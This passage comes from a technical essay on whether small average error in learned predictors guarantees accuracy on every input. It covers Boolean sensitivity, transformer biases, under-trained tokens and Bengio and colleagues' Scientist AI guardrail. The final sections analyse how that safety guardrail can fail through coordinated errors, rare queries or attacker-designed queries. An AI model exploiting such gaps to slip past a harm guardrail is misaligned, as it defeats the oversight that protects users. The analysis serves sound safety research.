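A random string differs from x₀ in about 500 bits, and almost always between 450 and 550. The earlier bound based on mean distance is therefore η ≤ ε + 500L, where L is the largest change in e from flipping one bit. With L = 0.01 the bound is ε + 5, which allows any error. As in the cube, the bound is useful only if e hardly varies between typical inputs. For example, L = 0.0001 gives a bound of ε + 0.05.

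Real questions are far from uniformly distributed, and the neighbourhoods of common questions have much more probability than in this example. The example is closer to long, unusual inputs, where many details can vary independently.

### Average and worst-case sensitivity

For functions with yes-or-no outputs, researchers measure roughness by sensitivity. The sensitivity of a function at a string is the number of single-bit flips that change its output there. Average sensitivity is the mean over all strings, and worst-case sensitivity is the maximum. The table gives both for strings of 1,000 bits.

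| Function | Average sensitivity | Worst-case sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| FIRST (the first bit) | 1 | 1 |
| MAJORITY (more ones than zeros) | 25 | 501 |
| PARITY (an even number of ones) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Yes for one particular string only | about 2⁻⁹⁸⁹ | 1,000 |

The last function is the bit-string version of a narrow spike. Its average sensitivity is almost zero, so a limit on average sensitivity, like a limit on the average gradient, doesn't rule out spikes.

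A limit on worst-case sensitivity does rule them out. Suppose the predictor and the target both return yes or no, and let S be the set of strings where the predictor is wrong. If the error has worst-case sensitivity s, then at each string in S at least n − s of the n possible flips lead to another string in S. Any non-empty set with this property contains at least 2^(n−s) strings.

The proof is by induction on d = n − s. For d = 0 there is nothing to prove. For larger d, choose two strings in S that differ in one bit, and split S into two parts by the value of that bit. Each string has only one neighbour with the other value, so it keeps at least d − 1 neighbours in its own part. Each part therefore has at least 2^(d−1) strings, so S has at least 2^d.

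So if the predictor is wrong on any string, it is wrong on at least a fraction 2^(−s) of all strings, whatever the length n. With s = 10, a predictor that makes any mistake has less than a 1-in-10,000 chance of passing 10,000 random tests. Passing them therefore practically guarantees accuracy at every input, in any number of dimensions.

However, the condition is strict, because the error's sensitivity can be as large as the sum of the predictor's and the target's. Both sensitivities must therefore be low everywhere. A function that depends on only a few bits meets this requirement, but MAJORITY doesn't. Its sensitivity is zero at about 95% of strings but about 500 at strings with nearly equal numbers of ones and zeros.

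### The low-sensitivity bias of transformers

Transformers tend to learn functions with low average sensitivity. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) trained small transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 ten-bit strings, labeled by random functions, and used each transformer to label the remaining strings. The resulting functions had lower average sensitivity than the random functions, and the difference was larger for smaller training sets.

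Self-attention averages over all the tokens in the input. Flipping one of n bits changes such an average by only about 1/n, so the network has to magnify the change for it to affect the answer. Layer normalization can do this because it divides activations by their standard deviation, which may be tiny. Hahn and Rofin prove that a transformer with high average sensitivity on long inputs needs either large weights or strong magnification by layer normalization. They also prove that a tiny random change to the weights of such a transformer tends to substantially change the function it computes. These transformers are therefore isolated in weight space, and training rarely reaches them.

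This helps with a pointwise guarantee only if the target has low sensitivity too. If the right answer depends on every digit of a long number, a predictor with low sensitivity must be wrong on many inputs. The theory also concerns very long inputs and transformers that read the whole string at once and return a single output. Hahn and Rofin leave open whether it applies to the transformers in most language models, where each token can draw only on earlier ones.

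Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, study the whole distribution of sensitivities instead of the average. They prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely has many strings of sensitivity zero once the inputs are long enough. PARITY and FIRST have no such strings, so a transformer with random weights almost never computes either of them at every length. In experiments, though, transformers learned FIRST reliably at moderate lengths. Because the theorem guarantees flatness only around some strings, it doesn't provide a pointwise bound, which needs flatness around all of them.

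One of Kövér and colleagues' results does cover every string. In practice, developers add a small constant κ to the variance in layer normalization to avoid dividing by zero. They show that flipping one bit then changes the transformer's output by at most C/n, where C doesn't depend on the string or its length. Two random strings differ in about n/2 bits, so if the target were equally smooth, the pointwise error would exceed ε by no more than about C.

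But C is very large because it contains the factor (1 + 1/√κ)^(2N) for a network of N layers. With 12 layers and κ = 10⁻⁵, a common setting, this factor is about 10⁶⁰, so the limit on a single flip is meaningful only for inputs far longer than any computer could store.

Intermediate steps can lower the sensitivity of each prediction. To compute PARITY, a transformer can write down the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on. The correct answer at each step depends only on the previous result and one new bit. Hahn and Rofin found that a transformer trained this way no longer needed finely balanced weights, even for strings of about 300 bits. If the network used only those two bits at each step, there would be just four cases, and a developer could test them all. But the network receives the whole string at every step, so the developer would also have to show that the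 other bits have no effect.

### Tokens that hardly occur in training

The density condition fails for text, and this is unusually easy to see in a language model's vocabulary. The vocabulary is a fixed list of tokens, which developers usually compile from one collection of text before they train the model on another. Some tokens are common in the first collection but almost absent from the second. The model has an embedding (a list of numbers that represents the token) for each of these, but has had little or no training on them.

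Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, find these tokens without access to the training data. They look for embeddings close to those of tokens known to be unused or, in some models, close to zero. They then prompt the model to repeat each candidate token, and confirm the ones it gives a probability below 1%. The confirmed tokens typically make up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary.

A comparison of two models with essentially the same vocabulary supports the explanation. GPT-NeoX, whose developers used the same text for the vocabulary and for training, had 10 confirmed tokens. OLMo, which was trained on different text, had 178. OLMo's training data are public, and Land and Bartolo found that their measures follow a token's frequency in that data over ten orders of magnitude. The weights therefore give a rough estimate of input density, at least for single tokens.

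A text that contains one of these tokens has almost no probability under the training distribution, so an error on it barely changes the average error. Untrained embeddings also give no reason to expect the predictor to behave smoothly on such a text.

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example showing that the problem persists. A model described an icon library when asked about "fort awesome", which consists of ordinary tokens, but a fort-building game when asked about "fortawesome", which is a single token. The two texts differ by one space, but the model receives quite different inputs.

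Vocabulary design can reduce the number of under-trained tokens. *MUTANT* (2025) compared two vocabularies of similar size that share their first 90% of entries. One filled the remaining 10% with units of several words, while the other kept adding pieces of words. The vocabulary with multi-word units had far fewer under-trained tokens.

Developers can also repair a finished model without changing its weights. Tang and colleagues replace each faulty token with a sequence of well-trained tokens that spell the same text. They count a token as faulty if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters, a much broader test than the one Land and Bartolo used. Across ten models, the repair fixed 85% of the faulty tokens on average and lowered their share of the vocabulary from 14.9% to 2.3%. In effect, the method moves an input from a region of low density to one of higher density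 without changing its meaning.

### Token embeddings and the manifold hypothesis

If token embeddings lay on a smooth surface, the surface's dimension could replace the number of coordinates, as it does for images. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested for such a surface in four older open models. On a surface of dimension m, the number of neighbours within distance r of a token should grow like r^m, so its graph on logarithmic scales should be a straight line. The researchers rejected the hypothesis at a token if the slope changed significantly within a certain distance of it.

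| Model | Vocabulary | Tokens where the test rejected a surface | Median dimension at small distances | Median dimension at larger distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 108 | 5 |

The test rejected the hypothesis at only about 0.1% of tokens, but a failure to reject isn't evidence that a surface exists. A smooth surface with very sharp bends could also cause rejections. The wide range of estimated dimensions is more relevant to the error bounds, because the exponent 2/(m + 2) would differ greatly between tokens and between scales.

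These dimensions are also for single tokens. A question of 100 tokens with 6 dimensions each could have up to 600 dimensions, and halving the guaranteed pointwise error would then require dividing the mean squared error by 2⁶⁰². Grammar and meaning restrict which tokens can occur together, so the true number of dimensions is lower, but nobody has shown that it is low enough for the Lipschitz bound to be useful.

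Robinson and colleagues predict that a model will respond less stably to a prompt that contains one of the irregular tokens than to an equivalent prompt without one. They derived this from the geometry of the embeddings and did not measure the responses.

### Changes in wording

Several studies cited by Robinson and colleagues found that small changes in the wording or layout of a prompt can change a language model's behaviour. If the prompt's meaning stays the same, the target does too, so the error changes by exactly as much as the predictor's answer. Comparing the answers to such prompts therefore measures the roughness of the error e directly, unlike most measurements on networks.

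Splitting the same text into different tokens is an even cleaner test, because the characters stay the same. Tang and colleagues deleted the rules that build faulty tokens from smaller pieces and retested the whole vocabulary. In a Llama model with eight billion parameters, deleting the rules fixed 37% of the faulty tokens but broke 9.7% of the tokens that had worked. In a newer and larger Qwen model, it fixed 41% and broke 6.5%. For example, the word "Infrastructure" went from one token to three, and the Qwen model then failed at least one of the three tests on it.

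There is also evidence of stability. Most working tokens in this experiment still worked afterwards, although many had kept their original form. Tang and colleagues cite work from 2025 and 2026 in which some language models tolerated unusual ways of splitting text, or benefited from them. When the researchers chose a replacement for each faulty token separately and left the other tokens alone, they broke none of the working ones. The low-sensitivity bias of transformers also gives some reason to expect stability.

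These findings are compatible, because a predictor can be stable under most rewordings and unstable under a few. The errors on the arithmetic templates described at the start clustered in this way. If a developer tests 1,000 random pairs of equivalent prompts and finds that no answer changes, then with 95% confidence the answer changes for at most about 0.3% of such pairs. The bound for a group of wordings applies only if δ holds for every wording in the group, which random testing can't establish.

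A stable predictor can still give the same wrong answer to every wording of a question. But every wording then adds to the average error, so a test set is more likely to reveal the mistake.

### The Scientist AI predictor

Bengio and colleagues make a detailed safety argument for a predictor of this kind, which they call the Scientist AI Predictor. It estimates the probability of a statement in a given context. Its training data separate directly established facts, such as measurements and proofs, from records that somebody said something. This is meant to stop the predictor from treating a claim as true merely because many people repeat it.

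The target f* is a Bayesian posterior, obtained by updating prior probabilities for a very broad class of causal models of the world on the training data. The posterior can be wrong about the world if the data are insufficient or misleading. The error e measures only how far the predictor is from the posterior.

Bengio and colleagues require a training objective J that is zero if the predictor matches the posterior on every query and positive otherwise. The posterior is then the unique minimizer. Real training stops at some positive value of J, so a guarantee for any single query requires showing that a small J keeps the error on that query small.

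For example, let J be the mean excess log loss, with weight π(q) on query q. By Pinsker's inequality, q alone contributes at least 2π(q)e(q)² to J. Hence

|e(q)| ≤ √( J / (2π(q)) ).

If every query has positive weight, the error at each one goes to zero as J does. Bengio and colleagues derive this pointwise convergence for their predictor, and it requires no smoothness. The rate depends only on the query's weight, π(q). To guarantee an error of at most 0.1, J must be below 2 × 10⁻⁵ for a query with weight 0.001, and below 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ for one with weight 10⁻¹².

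Bengio and colleagues limit the length of queries, which makes their number finite if the vocabulary is finite. With finitely many queries, convergence at every query means that the largest error also goes to zero. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ texts of 100 tokens. Even if only one in 10²⁰⁰ of these is a valid query, some query has a weight of at most 10⁻³⁰⁰. Guaranteeing an error below 0.1 there would require J to be below 2 × 10⁻³⁰², which no practical amount of training could reach.

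For deployment, Bengio and colleagues assume without proof a weaker kind of convergence, in which the share of queries with an error above some shrinking threshold goes to zero as training continues. They use this assumption to show that overconfident answers become rare. An answer is overconfident at level ρ if the predicted probability is within ρ/2 of certainty but the posterior isn't within ρ. For ρ = 0.1, a prediction of 96% is overconfident if the posterior is 85%.

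Every overconfident answer has an error above ρ/2, so at most a fraction 4ε²/ρ² of deployment queries get overconfident answers, where ε is the average error over those queries. With ρ = 0.1, that is 4% for ε = 0.01 and 0.04% for ε = 0.001. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that after any finite amount of training, the predictor may still be overconfident on rare queries. They compare this to established scientific theories that fail when experiments reach untested conditions.

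Smoothness would give a rate for these rare queries, because the bound could then use the combined weight of a query and its neighbours. For example, a query with weight 10⁻¹² might belong to a group with total weight 0.001 in which the error varies by at most 0.05. With ε = 0.001, the bound for groups limits the query's error to about 0.08, while the finite-domain bound for the query alone is 1,000.

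### Consistency in place of distance

Logical rules can link queries that are far apart under any ordinary distance. The posterior probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. If the predictor's probabilities do too, its errors on the two are equal in size and opposite in sign. Adding "not" then leaves |e| unchanged even though it reverses the right answer, so the weights of the two queries can be pooled in the bound. The weights of equivalent statements in different words or languages can be pooled in the same way.

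Bengio and colleagues expect their training objective to penalize violations of such rules, including contradictions between paraphrases. This would give the predictor some of the benefits of smoothness. But the penalty is an average, so it can be small even when violations on rare queries are large. They also note that a practical predictor will never represent an exactly consistent distribution over all statements. To use consistency in a pointwise bound, a developer would need to enforce it for the relevant queries, for instance by asking about both a statement and its negation and combining the answers.

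### A safety bound that allows wrong answers

Bengio and colleagues add a guardrail rather than rest their safety argument on accuracy at every query. The guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the probability of a specified harm, and the system withholds the answer if the increase is too large. They count a predictor as dangerous if, even with the guardrail, the system would raise the log-odds of the harm under the posterior above a chosen limit.

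They consider harms that require many underestimates of risk, all favouring the same outcome. Scattered errors on rare queries wouldn't produce such a harm. Their theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when randomly initialized predictors are grouped into narrow bands by their value of J. C is the largest factor by which training can raise the share of dangerous predictors within a band. The proof multiplies R by C within each band and averages over the bands. The bound holds at every step of training, including long before the predictor is close to the posterior.

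Bengio and colleagues illustrate how small R might be with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might require 100 wrong safety judgments for each user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of the predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem itself doesn't assume independence.

Errors in one network are unlikely to be independent, because all its answers come from the same weights. Suppose one predictor in a thousand in some band misinterprets the description of the harm and makes all 10,000 errors as a result. R is then at least 0.001, however improbable those errors would be if they were independent. Smoothness makes errors more likely to occur together in one respect, since a smooth predictor that is wrong about one conversation is also wrong about similar ones.

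Average accuracy limits widespread faults of this kind. Bengio and colleagues require safety-relevant queries to have some minimum total weight in training. If that weight is 1%, an error of 0.5 on all of them adds at least 0.005 to the mean excess log loss, which would be easy to notice. A fault confined to conversations with a total weight of 10⁻⁸ can add as little as 5.5 × 10⁻⁹. The requirement sets a minimum density for the safety queries as a group, but individual queries can still be extremely rare.

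The bound is useful only if C × R is small, and neither number can be computed directly in practice. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because harmful errors must fit a precise pattern, and the number of possible errors is enormous. They acknowledge that this argument can fail if harmful errors lie in directions along which many predictors have nearly the same loss. Searching for dangerous predictors could show that R is large, but an unsuccessful search wouldn't prove that it is small. Random initialization almost never produces an accurate predictor, so the bands that matter most after training are the hardest to sample.

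The argument for a small C is that the training objective never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers on the world, so training does not directly favour dangerous predictors. Training could still favour them by accident if some feature it selects for happens to be common among them.

The argument also assumes that the posterior is safe behind the guardrail. If the training data contain no evidence of a hazard, a predictor that matches the posterior perfectly can still miss it. Many releases, each with an acceptable risk, could also add up to an unacceptable total risk, so Bengio and colleagues require a separate check on the whole deployment.

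The argument does not cover uncoordinated mistakes from limited data or computing power, or queries that an attacker designs. One wrong answer about a drug interaction can kill a patient even if coordinated errors are rare. A user asking such a question needs a bound on the error at that query or a way to check the answer, such as a proof, which some predictors can supply.
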